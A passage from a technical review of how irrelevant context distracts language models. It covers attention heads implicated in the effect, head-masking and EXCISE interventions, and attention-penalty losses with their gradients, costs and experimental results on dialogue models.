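To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch and trained the switches to find a small set whose removal would lower the context token's logit relative to the correct answer's. For questions about capital cities, the set contained 36 heads. One test put "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" in front of a question about Nigeria's capital. Turning off the 36 heads moved "Berlin" from second to 53rd among the model's predictions and "Moscow" from fourth to 68th.

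Across all the test questions about capitals, removing these heads moved the context token's average rank from about 38 to 1,290, compared with 1,757 with no context. This shows that the heads help to promote repeated tokens. But the correct capital ranked first throughout, even in the original model with the distractor present, so the experiment couldn't test whether removing the heads corrects wrong answers.

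Each type of fact also had its own set of heads, with some overlap. The sets ranged from 30 heads for countries' languages to 110 for companies' products. Turning off the capital-city heads reduced performance by 0.2 to 3% on tasks such as spelling correction and translation.

### How the correct answer loses support

Entrainment explains why "computers" becomes more likely after a sentence about computers, but not why the logit of "Berlin" falls, since raising one logit leaves the others unchanged. To find the cause, Kukreja and colleagues traced information from the input to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. They studied GPT-2 XL and four newer models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

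In early and middle layers, the feed-forward networks add information associated with a subject to its vector. An irrelevant sentence left this signal effectively unchanged for the word "Germany", so the model had not lost its information about Germany. The networks also added associated information to the vector for "Computers", and some attention heads then copied that word to the last position.

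The middle-layer heads that find an answer when the context states it gave unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19 to 27% for a correct answer in a matching sentence. "Berlin" was therefore losing support even though the information about Germany was intact and these heads attended to the right parts of the text.

Kukreja and colleagues then ran two experiments on all the attention heads in the middle third of the layers. In one, they blocked attention from the last position to the distractor. In the other, they left the attention unchanged and replaced each head's output at the last position with its output for the same question without the distractor.

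Blocking the attention raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17, which is small compared with the drop of 0.4 to 1.9 that the distractors caused in four of the models. Restoring the outputs recovered 41 to 90% of that drop. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, short distractors raised the correct answer's logit, and restoring the outputs had no clear effect when the distractors were long.

The two results can differ so much because a distractor can affect the answer indirectly. Heads in earlier layers can move information from the distractor into the question's own tokens, so a middle-layer head that attends only to the question still picks it up. The distractor can also change the query at the last position, which changes the attention weights on every other token. Restoring the outputs removes these indirect effects, but blocking the direct connection does not.

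An attention penalty that counted only the last position's attention to distractors in the middle layers would act on connections with little direct effect on the answer. To reach the indirect routes, it would have to cover other positions and layers too. The experiment shows that a distractor can still affect the output of one part of a model when that part's attention to it is low. But its results can't be used to predict what training with such a penalty would achieve, because the rest of the model can adapt during training but not to a block applied afterwards.

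Restoring the outputs is not a practical remedy because it requires running the model on the question without the distractor, and it also reduces the benefit of useful text. When the context stated the answer, restoration removed 33–87% of the gain the context had produced in the correct answer's logit.

### Scoring the intrusion heads

To find a more selective remedy, Kukreja and colleagues scored every head in the model on two quantities. One is *a*, the attention mass that the last position gives to the distractor. The other is *D*, the head's direct contribution to the correct answer, which measures how far the head's output points in the direction that raises that token's logit. The score is an average over many questions:

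intrusion score = average of a × max(0, D without distractor − D with distractor)

For example, suppose a head gives the distractor an attention mass of 0.4 and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Its score on this question is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the mass were 0.05, the same fall would give only 0.015, and a head whose contribution rose would get zero. The highest-scoring heads, called intrusion heads, are therefore those that attend to distractors and whose contribution to the correct answer falls. The score alone doesn't prove that the attention causes the fall.

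In every model except GPT-2 XL, most of the top 20 heads were in the last third of the layers. In GPT-2 XL, half were. For further tests, the researchers used 20 high-scoring heads that were not among the 40 best at reading answers from helpful context. They split each head's output into the part from the distractor's tokens and the part from everything else. The table shows how a short distractor changed the heads' combined contribution to the correct answer.

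| Model | Total change | From distractor tokens | From all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | −2.91 |

The heads' support for "Berlin" fell because the question's own tokens, including the last one, contributed less, not because the distractor, a sentence about computers, directly reduced it. This pattern is strong in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, but the changes in Llama and Mistral are very small. The distractor's tokens did add support for distractor words, supplying about a third of that increase in Mistral and 94% in Qwen.

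The evidence suggests that the question's tokens contributed less partly because they received less attention and partly because their content had changed. The short distractor took between 9 and 25% of these heads' attention. In Llama and Mistral, almost all of this came from the token at the start of the input, so the words of the question lost very little. In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, about nine percentage points came from the words that state what the question asks for, such as "capital". Neutral filler of the same length caused much of the same loss of support for the correct answer, so part of the damage comes from adding any text at all. The filler did not reproduce the extra support for distractor words.

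### Masking ten heads

Switching off an intrusion head would also remove its useful contribution from the question. Kukreja and colleagues instead used an attention knockout, which blocked only the connections from the last position to the distractor in the chosen heads.

Call the distractor's part of the head's output P and the rest U, so that the output is P + U. Blocking the distractor removes P. The remaining weights must still sum to 1, so softmax divides each of them by 1 − a, where *a* is the mass that the distractor had. The new output is U / (1 − a), and the change is

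change in output = −P + (a / (1 − a)) × U

If the distractor had an attention mass of 0.4, masking it multiplies the other weights by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. Suppose the head added 0.9 to the logit of "Berlin", all of it from U, and 0.7 to the logit of "computers", with 0.6 from P and 0.1 from U. Masking removes P's contribution and scales U's by 1.67, so the head now adds 1.5 to "Berlin" and 0.17 to "computers". But if earlier layers have already carried distractor content into the question's tokens, that content is part of U, and the mask amplifies it too.

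The researchers used simple factual questions to choose about ten heads per model. They then applied the same mask to the arithmetic benchmarks GSM-DC and GSM-IC, to HotpotQA, whose questions require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer, and to PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical abstracts. Recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that an intervention restores.

| Test | Mask on ten heads | Mask on twenty heads | Oracle patch |
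|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The larger mask did worse because it included heads that also attend to useful context. The smaller mask, which covered ten heads, had one of its clearest successes with Llama on HotpotQA. Eight irrelevant paragraphs cut the model's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%.

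Other results were weaker. With four irrelevant paragraphs, the mask left Llama's accuracy unchanged and lowered Qwen's from 50% to 46%. On PubMedQA, adding one irrelevant abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask then lowered it to 57%. Recovery on PubMedQA was 45.3% in the paper's second calculation, which includes only conditions with results for all three interventions. Using that figure would lower the overall average from 57% to about 52%.

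The oracle patch replaces the vector at the last position with the one from a run without the distractor, and repeats this for every token the model writes. The replacement happens late in the network, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama. The vector already holds most of the prediction by then, so patching comes close to running the model on the clean question and copying in its answer. The 97.6% is therefore useful as a reference, but it is weak evidence of where the distraction began. Using the patch also requires already having the clean input.

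The success of the ten-head mask is also hard to explain fully. On factual prompts like those used to find the heads, short distractors lowered Llama's logit for the correct answer by about 1.5, and long ones lowered it by about 1.9. The mask raised that logit by only 0.009 and 0.015, respectively. This increase can't account for much of the gain in accuracy, at least in Llama. The mask may help more by lowering the logits of distractor words.

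Within each model, repeating the search on each test found nine or ten of the same ten heads. None of Llama's top 20 intrusion heads was among the 36 capital-city heads in *Llama See, Llama Do*. This is only weak evidence that the two groups are separate, because 20 heads picked at random would miss all 36 about half the time.

### When the added text points to the right answer

An attention head that carries unwanted information from the context may also carry useful information. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice medical exam questions with added distractors, which evoke a particular wrong option but have no bearing on the case. In one example, the correct answer was "smudge cells", but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switched to "teardrop cells" when an added sentence said that the patient's aunt had a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Accuracy on such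 questions fell by 19 to 32 percentage points across nine models, some of them built for medicine or reasoning.

Following earlier work on entrainment, the researchers searched for attention heads to mask in four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They then tested the masks on questions where the added sentence pointed to a wrong option and on questions where it pointed to the correct one. The table gives the four models' average accuracy.

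| Intervention | Sentence points to a wrong option | Sentence points to the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Masking selected heads | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Blocking all attention to the sentence | 64.4% | 65.0% |

A model that ignored the added sentence would score about the same in both columns. Blocking all attention to the sentence had this effect, but masking heads made the models avoid whichever option the sentence suggested, even when that option was correct. The head search in *Llama See, Llama Do* could have the same weakness, because it favoured heads whose removal made the context's token less likely relative to the correct answer, and in its data the context's token was always wrong.

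Masking heads therefore helped on average across the four models only when the context was misleading, and each model needed its own mask. This does not directly test the ten-head mask of Kukreja and colleagues, who chose their heads differently and excluded those best at reading helpful text. When the context stated the correct answer, masking 20 heads chosen this way lowered that answer's log-probability by 0.007 to 0.024, while masking retrieval heads lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189. Their experiments did not cover the different case of a sentence that only hints at the right answer.

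The successful intervention in the medical experiment was also much broader than the earlier masks. Hong and colleagues blocked attention to the distractor from every later position, in every layer and head, which closed the indirect routes through the question's tokens as well as the direct one. In a check on Llama, deleting the distractor gave nearly the same accuracy as blocking attention to it. A penalty that covered every head and position would come close to a complete block as the attention mass on the distractor approached zero.

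In ordinary use, nobody has marked which sentence to block, so the EXCISE method tries to find it. It blocks each sentence in turn and picks the one whose removal most reduces the logit gap between the model's two leading options. In a question with no irrelevant text, that sentence is often a key medical finding, so EXCISE also compares the model's internal vectors for the sentence with those for the rest of the case. It blocks the sentence only if the two fit poorly.

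This raised accuracy on the targeted distractors by 16.7 to 22.8 percentage points in three models and lowered accuracy on clean questions by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Without the second step, accuracy on clean questions fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points. The method needs about 25 passes through the model per question, which makes it 18 to 20 times slower than answering normally.

The second step works because the mismatch can be detected inside the model even when its answer is wrong. In questions where a distractor had changed the answer from right to wrong, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence in 78 to 93% of cases. The mismatch can also appear in the model's written reasoning. When Llama reasoned step by step about the patient whose aunt had a parrot, it described the parrot as a red herring, then used it as a clue and chose "teardrop cells". When attention to the parrot sentence was blocked,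 it chose "smudge cells".

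## How a penalty on attention to distractors is built

EXCISE has to search for the distractor each time a model answers a question, whereas an attention penalty requires the distractor's location only during training. The aim is for the trained model to give irrelevant text little attention even when nobody has marked it. *Lost in the Noise* calls for methods that suppress harmful attention to distractors in this way, though its own remedy does not do so.

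### The training procedure

Xing and Gulla developed their procedure for dialogue models, but the same steps apply to any model with attention:

1. Take a training example and choose one or more distractors for it, usually from other examples.
2. With a fixed probability, insert them into the input at random positions. Leave the correct answer unchanged.
3. Make a mask m, a list with one entry per input token: 1 for a distractor token and 0 for any other.
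4. Run the model on the input, compute the task loss, and read the attention weights a_j.
5. Compute the penalty R from the mask and the attention weights.
6. Adjust the model's parameters to lower L_task + λR.
7. After training, discard the mask. The finished model receives ordinary text and runs at its ordinary speed.

Xing and Gulla used chat logs in which people solve technical problems with Ubuntu, an operating system. They inserted random messages from other conversations anywhere before the last message, which the model must answer. They tried insertion probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The probability of 1 did worse, and they suggest one reason is that the model never trains on a clean conversation.

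A random message from another Ubuntu conversation could occasionally be useful. The mask would still label it a distractor, so the penalty would train the model to ignore relevant text. Distractors about a very different subject avoid this problem but are easier to recognise.

Competing instructions need more care than irrelevant text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) puts each instruction and each piece of data in its own labelled block, with another block stating which instruction to carry out on which data. It then adds one to three distractor instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to each training example, without changing the target output. This is distractor augmentation with no loss on attention, but the labelled blocks would supply the mask for such a loss.

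### Three ways to penalise attention

Take a single attention head and a single position that is gathering information. The attention mass on the distractors is

M = Σ_j m_j a_j

The simplest penalty is M itself. Pruthi and colleagues used a logarithm instead:

R = −log(1 − M)

Here 1 − M is the mass on all the other tokens. The penalty is zero when the distractors receive no attention and grows without limit as M approaches 1. Pruthi and colleagues applied it to words that the model needed, such as "she" in a task where gender predicted the answer, but the formula is the same for distractors. Xing and Gulla used the mean squared weight on the distractors, where n is the number of tokens:

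R = (1/n) Σ_j m_j a_j²

Suppose the input has ten tokens, two of which are distractors with an attention weight of 0.2 each. The plain mass penalty is the sum of the distractor weights, 0.4. The log penalty is −log(1 − 0.4), or about 0.51. The mean square penalty adds the squares of the distractor weights and divides by the ten tokens, which gives (0.04 + 0.04) / 10, or 0.008.

The mean square depends on how the distractor attention is divided among tokens as well as on its total. If a single distractor token received the whole 0.4, the penalty would be 0.016, and if four tokens received 0.1 each, it would be 0.004. A model can therefore lower this penalty by spreading the same attention over more distractor tokens. Each of the other two formulas would give the same value in all three cases.

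This matters when comparing the models that Xing and Gulla trained, some of which attended to whole messages, with one weight per message, and others to single tokens. In a conversation of eight messages of 20 tokens each, suppose two distractor messages each hold 0.2 of the attention. With one weight per message, the penalty is 0.08 / 8, or 0.01. With one weight per token, and the attention spread evenly within each message, it is 0.000025. The first penalty is 400 times the second, although the distractors hold 40% of the attention in both cases.

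### Losses that reward relevant input

Other kinds of attention supervision specify where attention should go. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, trained models that answer questions about images. A segmentation program marked the region of the image that a phrase described, and their loss, called selective probability mass concentration (sPMC), is the negative logarithm of the attention mass on that region:

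R = −log Σ_{j in target} a_j

If the target is every token except the distractors, the sum is 1 − M and the loss becomes −log(1 − M), which is the log penalty of Pruthi and colleagues. The two losses differ only when some tokens are neither target nor distractor. Suppose one of the eight non-distractor tokens in the example holds the answer and has a weight of 0.1. If that token is the only target, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. Lowering it means taking attention from the two distractors and also from the seven neutral tokens, which may include the instruction or the rest of the question.

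Deng and colleagues also write the loss in terms of the scores s_j that go into the softmax:

R = log Σ_{all j} exp(s_j) − log Σ_{j in target} exp(s_j)

Computing the penalty from the scores is numerically safer than computing it as −log(1 − M). If a distractor's score is 20 above that of the only other token, its weight M is so close to 1 that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Then −log(1 − M) gives infinity, while the version with scores gives the correct value of about 20.

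Two details of sPMC would change its effect as a distractor penalty. Its softmax covers only the image tokens, so the loss doesn't measure how attention is divided between the image and the text. It also averages the scores over the chosen heads before applying the softmax, so opposite scores can cancel. For example, suppose there are two tokens, a target and a distractor, and two heads. If one head scores the distractor 4 points above the target and the other scores it 4 points below, the average scores are equal and the loss is 0.69. Computing the loss for each head and then averaging gives 2.02, because one head puts 98% of its attention on the distractor.

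In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with a penalty equal to the mean attention per pixel outside the relevant object minus the mean attention per pixel inside it, with a weight of 1. They argue that a loss that only suppresses attention outside the object cannot correct a model that overlooks part of the object. To test this, they simulated attention maps that covered less and less of the object. Their loss rose steadily, while a suppress-only loss did not change.

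The objection is weaker for the attention weights inside a transformer. In *CAMAL*, "attention" means a Grad-CAM heatmap, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of an image supports the chosen class. The heatmap's values don't have to sum to 1, so a model can lower them outside the object without changing them inside. Softmax weights do sum to 1, so any weight the distractors lose goes to other tokens. If every token is either relevant or a distractor, the difference of averages acts like the plain mass with a different penalty weight. In the ten-token example, the difference is 0.4/2 − 0.6/8 = 0.125, which equals 0.625 × M − 0.125.

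A stricter alternative is to specify the whole pattern of attention, for example equal weights on all target tokens. Suppose a model gives the two distractors no attention, one useful target token 0.93, and the other seven target tokens 0.01 each. The log penalty is then zero. A cross-entropy loss with equal weights on the eight target tokens as its goal is 4.04, about twice its minimum of 2.08, and training would push the model to attend less to the useful token. Deng and colleagues found that a loss of this kind left models worse than no attention training. *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (2025), which trained a search model to imitate another model's attention, likewise got its worst results from matching the full distribution.

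### Gradients and the penalty weight

Training lowers a loss by following its gradient, so the push on a distractor's score matters more than the size of the penalty. *FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced a fast way of computing attention, gives the rule for passing gradients through the softmax. Write g_j for the rate at which a loss changes with the weight a_j. The gradient on the score s_k is then

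∂R/∂s_k = a_k (g_k − Σ_j a_j g_j)

For the plain mass, g_j is 1 for a distractor and 0 for any other token. For the log penalty, a distractor's g_j is 1 / (1 − M), and for the mean square it is 2a_j / n. The gradients on a distractor's score are therefore

plain mass: a_k (1 − M) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

log penalty: a_k = 0.2

mean square: (2/n) a_k (a_k − Σ_j m_j a_j²) = 0.2 × 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.08) = 0.0048

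A positive gradient means that training lowers the score. The three formulas give very different results depending on how much attention the distractors hold.

| Distractor tokens | All tokens | Weight of each distractor | M | Plain mass | Log penalty | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.0048 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.0005 |
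| 100 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0000001 |

In the third row, the distractors hold nearly all the attention, yet the plain mass and the mean square give almost no gradient to reduce it, because the softmax is so lopsided that a small change in the scores barely changes the weights. The log penalty corrects for this by dividing the gradient of the mass by 1 − M. The resulting gradient on a score never exceeds the token's own weight, so it stays below 1 even when the penalty is very large.

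The last row shows dilution, where a long distractor receives half the attention in tiny portions. In this case, the gradient of the log penalty is 40,000 times that of the mean-square penalty. The mean-square penalty is therefore better suited to a few conspicuous distractors than to long irrelevant documents.

The mean square can also raise a distractor's score. If the two distractors in the example had weights of 0.35 and 0.05, the gradient on the weaker one's score would be 0.2 × 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.125), or −0.00075, so training would briefly raise that score. The gradient on the stronger one's score would be positive and 21 times as large, so their total weight would still fall.

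Because of these differences, a penalty weight λ can't be interpreted without its formula. In the ten-token example, with a λ of 1 for both, the log penalty of Pruthi and colleagues pushes about 42 times as hard as the mean-square penalty of Xing and Gulla. To match the push of the plain mass penalty with a λ of 1, the log penalty would need a λ of 0.6 and the mean square a λ of 25. These conversions hold only for that example's attention weights, so a fair comparison of two formulas has to tune λ separately for each.

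The task loss acts on the same scores through the same rule. Its g_j depends on the token's value vector and measures how much adding more of that vector would raise the task loss. If a distractor does no harm in a particular example, the task loss barely changes its score, however much attention it receives, but the penalty still lowers it. That may help with later inputs where similar text does do harm, but it also means the penalty keeps changing the model when there is little task error left to correct.

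Few published studies test different values of λ. *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* got its best results with a λ of 0.1. It attributes the worse results at higher values to errors in the attention the model was learning to imitate, and those at lower values to guidance that was too weak to use. On an easier benchmark, the choice of λ made little difference. Labels for inserted distractors contain fewer errors than imitated attention, so a distractor penalty might tolerate a larger λ, but the paper doesn't test this.

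### Which heads to include

The penalty needs a rule for combining values across a model's attention heads. Pruthi and colleagues tried two. One averages the log penalty over the heads, and the other uses only the head with the most attention on the designated words. Suppose a layer has 12 heads, one of which puts 99% of its attention on the distractors while the other 11 put 1% each. The average penalty is 0.39 and the worst-head penalty is 4.6. Averaging the attention before taking the logarithm gives 0.10, because the mean attention on the distractors is only 9%.

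Before any penalty, BERT's attention to gendered words when predicting people's occupations averaged 13.9% across heads but reached 99.7% in the most attentive head. A penalty on the highest attention in any head acts only on that head until another becomes the highest. A penalty on the average acts on every head at once, but the gradient for each is divided by the number of heads.

Deng and colleagues instead chose a fixed set of heads before training. On a sample of images, they measured how strongly each head responded to the image and how much of its image attention fell on the correct region. They kept the heads that passed a threshold on both measures. This left 69 of 448 heads in Qwen3-VL-2B, 35 of 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 37 of 256 in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. They measured response as the average score on image tokens before the softmax. This differs from attention because adding a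 constant to every score in a row changes the average but not the softmax output.

Their method selects heads that already attend to roughly the right place and strengthens them. A distractor penalty could reasonably select the opposite kind, such as the intrusion heads of Kukreja and colleagues, which attend to distractors and lose support for the correct answer. The log penalty will hardly affect a head that already ignores distractors, because there is little attention mass to remove. Including every head is also risky, because some heads need to attend to all of the text. For example, a head that tracks punctuation or sentence boundaries may have to attend to a distractor.

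### Which layers and positions to include

Deng and colleagues compared several choices of heads and layers in Qwen3-VL-2B on five measures. Selected heads in the last 12 of the 28 layers did best on all five. Using all heads was about 6% worse on average, and random heads from the same late layers were 3.9 points worse. Selected heads from the first eight layers were about 10 points worse, and selected heads from all layers were in between.

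The placement of the trainable parameters may explain part of the gap between early and late layers. Deng and colleagues froze the original model and trained small added matrices, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which in this model they added only to the first 14 layers. A loss on late layers can train the added matrices in all 14, while a loss on the first eight layers can train only those in the first eight. If the comparison used the same arrangement throughout, the early version had fewer parameters to train. Training also changed the late heads only indirectly, by altering the vectors that earlier layers passed to them, because their own query and key matrices stayed frozen.

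Huynh and colleagues instead found that distractor images affected their models' answers largely through attention from the text tokens to those images in the middle layers. This need not contradict Deng and colleagues, who studied where extra attention to relevant regions helps, not how distractors do harm. The evidence on harm seems more relevant to a distractor penalty. By the late layers, other positions may already have copied the distractor's content, and reducing direct attention to it would come too late.

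The positions to penalise depend on the model. Xing and Gulla computed a separate loss for every word of the reply, except in models that used the same attention weights throughout. Deng and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the answer. For BERT, Pruthi and colleagues penalised only attention from the special token at the start of the input, which BERT uses for classification. They could do so because they had blocked all attention between the designated words and the rest of the text, so only the special token could combine information from both.

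An ordinary language model has no such block, so with a penalty on only the answer tokens, the distractor could still affect the answer indirectly through the question's tokens.

In a model that generates text from left to right, the penalty needs to apply only to positions that come after the distractor and aren't themselves part of a distractor. Earlier positions cannot attend to the distractor, so their penalty is always zero. Positions within the distractor should be left out because, if a distractor opens the input, its tokens can attend only to the distractor, which makes M equal to 1 and the log penalty infinite, whatever the model does. For an irrelevant passage between a document and a question, the penalty then applies to the tokens of the question and the answer.

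### Where the attention goes instead

The gradients on the scores in a row sum to zero. In the ten-token example, the log penalty pushes each distractor's score down with a strength of 0.2. If the other eight tokens have equal weights, it pushes each of their scores up with a strength of 0.05. In general, the upward push on each of the other tokens is proportional to the attention it already has.

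The penalty favours the attention sink at the start of the input. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.46 and the other seven permitted tokens have 0.02 each. The penalty then pushes the sink's score up 23 times as strongly as the score of the token with the answer. A real update changes parameters that all the scores share, so the actual changes in the scores will differ, but the penalty itself gives relevant tokens no preference over the sink. The sink can dominate attention. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a model gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context after standard fine-tuning on long inputs.

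Moving attention from a distractor to the sink would still reduce the content that the distractor adds, but it would not restore the attention that the relevant text lost. Whether this is enough to correct an error depends on which of the two effects caused it.

Attention moved to different places in different experiments. In Xing and Gulla's best model, training moved it towards the last message, which is often a sensible place for it. Pruthi and colleagues found that their penalty left attention on useful permitted words such as "medicine", whereas an earlier loss that pushed attention as far as possible from its original pattern put nearly all of it on one uninformative word. In Pruthi and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence models, attention sometimes moved only one or two positions from the penalised word.

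*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) used a related loss to make a model forget chosen facts. The loss compares the model's attention with a copy in which the weights on the fact-bearing words are reduced. After training, attention had moved from names and occupations to neutral and grammatical words. This is the desired result for forgetting, but for a model with distractors in its input, moving attention to words like "the" would be harmless but not useful.

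*AttnComp* (2025) chooses the destination explicitly. It is a filter that reads retrieved documents before a language model does and passes on the relevant ones. Before training, the filter gave a lot of attention to irrelevant text, especially when none of the documents was relevant. The training loss has two parts:

L = L_doc + λ L_ins

The loss L_doc trains attention to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. The loss L_ins trains attention to go to the instruction at the start of the input when no document is relevant, and to stay away from it otherwise. Some training examples contain only irrelevant documents, so that the filter is trained on this case. The same idea would work in a question-answering model, by combining a distractor penalty with a reward for attention to the question.

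*LongAttnComp* (2026) describes training the filter by freezing the lower layers of a language model and changing only one attention layer above them, which holds about 0.5% of the parameters. This is enough to choose documents, but it could not change how distractors affect the frozen layers.

### Computing cost

An attention penalty adds no computation when the finished model is used, but it can make training take much more memory. Step 4 reads the attention weights, and each head has N × N of them for an input of N tokens. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains how the method from *FlashAttention* avoids storing these weights. The method processes the input in blocks, keeps only the output and a few statistics for each row, and recomputes the weights when it needs them for the gradients. Memory then grows in proportion to N instead of N².

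A penalty that requires the full table of weights gives up this saving. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers of 32 heads. With an input of 8,192 tokens and two bytes per weight, one layer's table takes 4.3 gigabytes and all 32 layers take 137 gigabytes, for a single training example. If the penalty covers only attention from 100 answer tokens, the weights for one layer take about 52 megabytes.

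The fast code can also compute the attention mass, M. Attention returns the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Replacing each value vector with a single number, 0 for a distractor and 1 for any other token, makes the same calculation return 1 − M. The code never has to store the table, and its usual backward pass supplies the gradient. This method requires a second attention calculation in every penalised layer. It works for the plain mass and the log penalty, which depend only on M, but not for the mean square, which needs the square of each weight.

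Writing new code for the penalty can introduce instability. *VMonarch* (2026), a study of video generation, computed the entropy of the attention weights (a measure of how evenly they are spread) inside fast attention code. The gradient from the entropy tended to overwhelm the gradient from the attention output and made training unstable. A smaller λ might have reduced the imbalance, but the entropy calculation was also numerically unstable.

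Rounding causes problems even without an additional loss. *FLAMIA* (2026) studies attention code that uses very low-precision numbers. In exact arithmetic, the gradients in each row sum to zero, but this fails when the forward and backward calculations round differently. The mismatch could destabilise training even when the gradients at each step looked almost right. A penalty that recomputes the attention weights separately could introduce the same kind of mismatch, and a short test run might not reveal it.

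Using heatmaps removes the need for the table of weights but requires computing additional gradients. Hundal and colleagues showed that a single backward pass on the sum of the class scores gives the same heatmaps as a separate pass for every image, so they run only one additional pass per batch. Training took 0.2% to 73% longer, with the transformer models taking 52% to 64% longer.

Preparing labels can take longer than training. Deng and colleagues trained on 332,480 combinations of image, question and mask, and training their smallest model took 2 hours and 25 minutes on one graphics processor. Extracting a phrase took 0.04 seconds and producing a mask took 0.18 seconds, so preparing the masks took about 20 hours if every combination needed both steps. Inserted distractors don't require this preparation.

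## What attention losses achieved in experiments

Lowering a model's attention to distractors is useful only if its answers improve, and experiments have produced better evidence about attention than about answers. Xing and Gulla penalised attention to inserted text in dialogue models but measured only where the attention went. Deng and colleagues and Hundal and colleagues measured accuracy, but on images. LeaF improved answers to maths and programming problems by removing misleading words during training, but it did not use a loss term on attention weights.

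### Dialogue models on Ubuntu chat logs

Xing and Gulla trained recurrent networks with attention, in five designs, on about 480,000 conversations from the Ubuntu logs and tested them on 10,000 others. The simplest design attends to single tokens, and the other four attend to whole messages. Two of the four use static attention, which computes the weights once, from the last message, and keeps them for the whole reply. The other two use dynamic attention, which computes new weights for every word of the reply. One static and one dynamic design also have utterance integration, a further recurrent network that reads all the messages in order and passes a summary to the start of the reply. A distractor can affect the reply through this summary even if it receives no attention.

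Xing and Gulla trained 20 models, covering each design without distractors and with the penalty at three insertion probabilities. As a control, they trained three more models on inserted distractors without the penalty, to separate its effect from that of seeing distractors. All three used static attention with utterance integration (StaticUI), chosen because it had given the best overall results. This choice may exaggerate the penalty's advantage.

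The nine test sets add distractors in pairs, always before the last message, to conversations that normally have four to eight messages. Three sets use random messages from other conversations, inserted with a probability of 0.5, 0.7 or 1. The other six use one of two fixed pairs of sentences, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the earlier messages. One pair has common words ("why should I help you" and "I have my right"), and the other has words that are rare in the Ubuntu logs ("would you have lunch?" and "I should have lunch").

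Their measure compares the distractors with the genuine messages that come before the last one:

ratio = average over conversations of (mean attention per distractor / mean attention per earlier message)

If each distractor receives 6% of the attention and each earlier message 8%, the ratio is 0.75. A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means a distractor gets as much attention as a genuine earlier message. The ratio excludes the last message.

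The table shows StaticUI's results when every test conversation contained two random distractors. A score of 100 means a message received an equal share of the attention, and 50 means half that. Perplexity was measured on conversations without distractors.

| Training | Distractor score | Earlier-message score | Ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 47.7 | 62.7 | 0.76 | 44.6 |
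| Inserted at 0.7, no penalty | 44.3 | 64.4 | 0.69 | 44.1 |
| Inserted at 0.7, with penalty | 34.0 | 52.1 | 0.65 | 44.9 |
| Always inserted, no penalty | 60.3 | 87.6 | 0.69 | 44.1 |
| Always inserted, with penalty | 76.7 | 81.2 | 0.94 | 49.6 |

At an insertion probability of 0.7, training on distractors with the penalty lowered the ratio from 0.76 to 0.65. Training on them without the penalty lowered it by 0.07, about two thirds of that improvement. At a probability of 0.5, the ratio was 0.72 without the penalty and 0.70 with it, so exposure to distractors again accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

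The penalty looks more effective when measured by attention to the distractors themselves. Exposure alone lowered their score only from 47.7 to 44.3, and adding the penalty lowered it a further 23%, to 34.0. But the penalty also lowered the score of the genuine earlier messages by 19%, from 64.4 to 52.1, so it reduced attention to everything before the last message and did little to separate distractors from genuine text.

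If the average scores applied exactly to a conversation of six messages with two distractors added, the attention would divide as follows.

| Training | Two distractors | Five earlier messages | Last message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Inserted at 0.7, no penalty | 11% | 40% | 49% |
| Inserted at 0.7, with penalty | 9% | 33% | 59% |

Exposure to distractors during training, without the penalty, moved a little attention from the distractors to the earlier messages. The penalty moved about ten percentage points of attention to the last message, mostly from genuine text. It had the same effect in conversations without distractors, where the average score of the earlier messages was 55.4 after exposure alone and 43.7 with the penalty.

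This is probably because the distractors always came before the last message, so a model could lower the penalty by attending more to the last message, without learning to recognise a distractor. That may do little harm in technical support, where the last message usually matters most, but it would work poorly when the answer depends on something said earlier. Xing and Gulla prefer the ratio to the raw attention because some earlier messages matter.

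### Fixed sentences and other designs

With the fixed sentences, the distractors' position affected the ratio more than the training did. These are StaticUI's results, with an insertion probability of 0.7 in the last two columns.

| Distractors in the test | No distractors in training | Inserted, no penalty | Inserted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, beginning | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
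| Common words, middle | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Common words, end | 1.32 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
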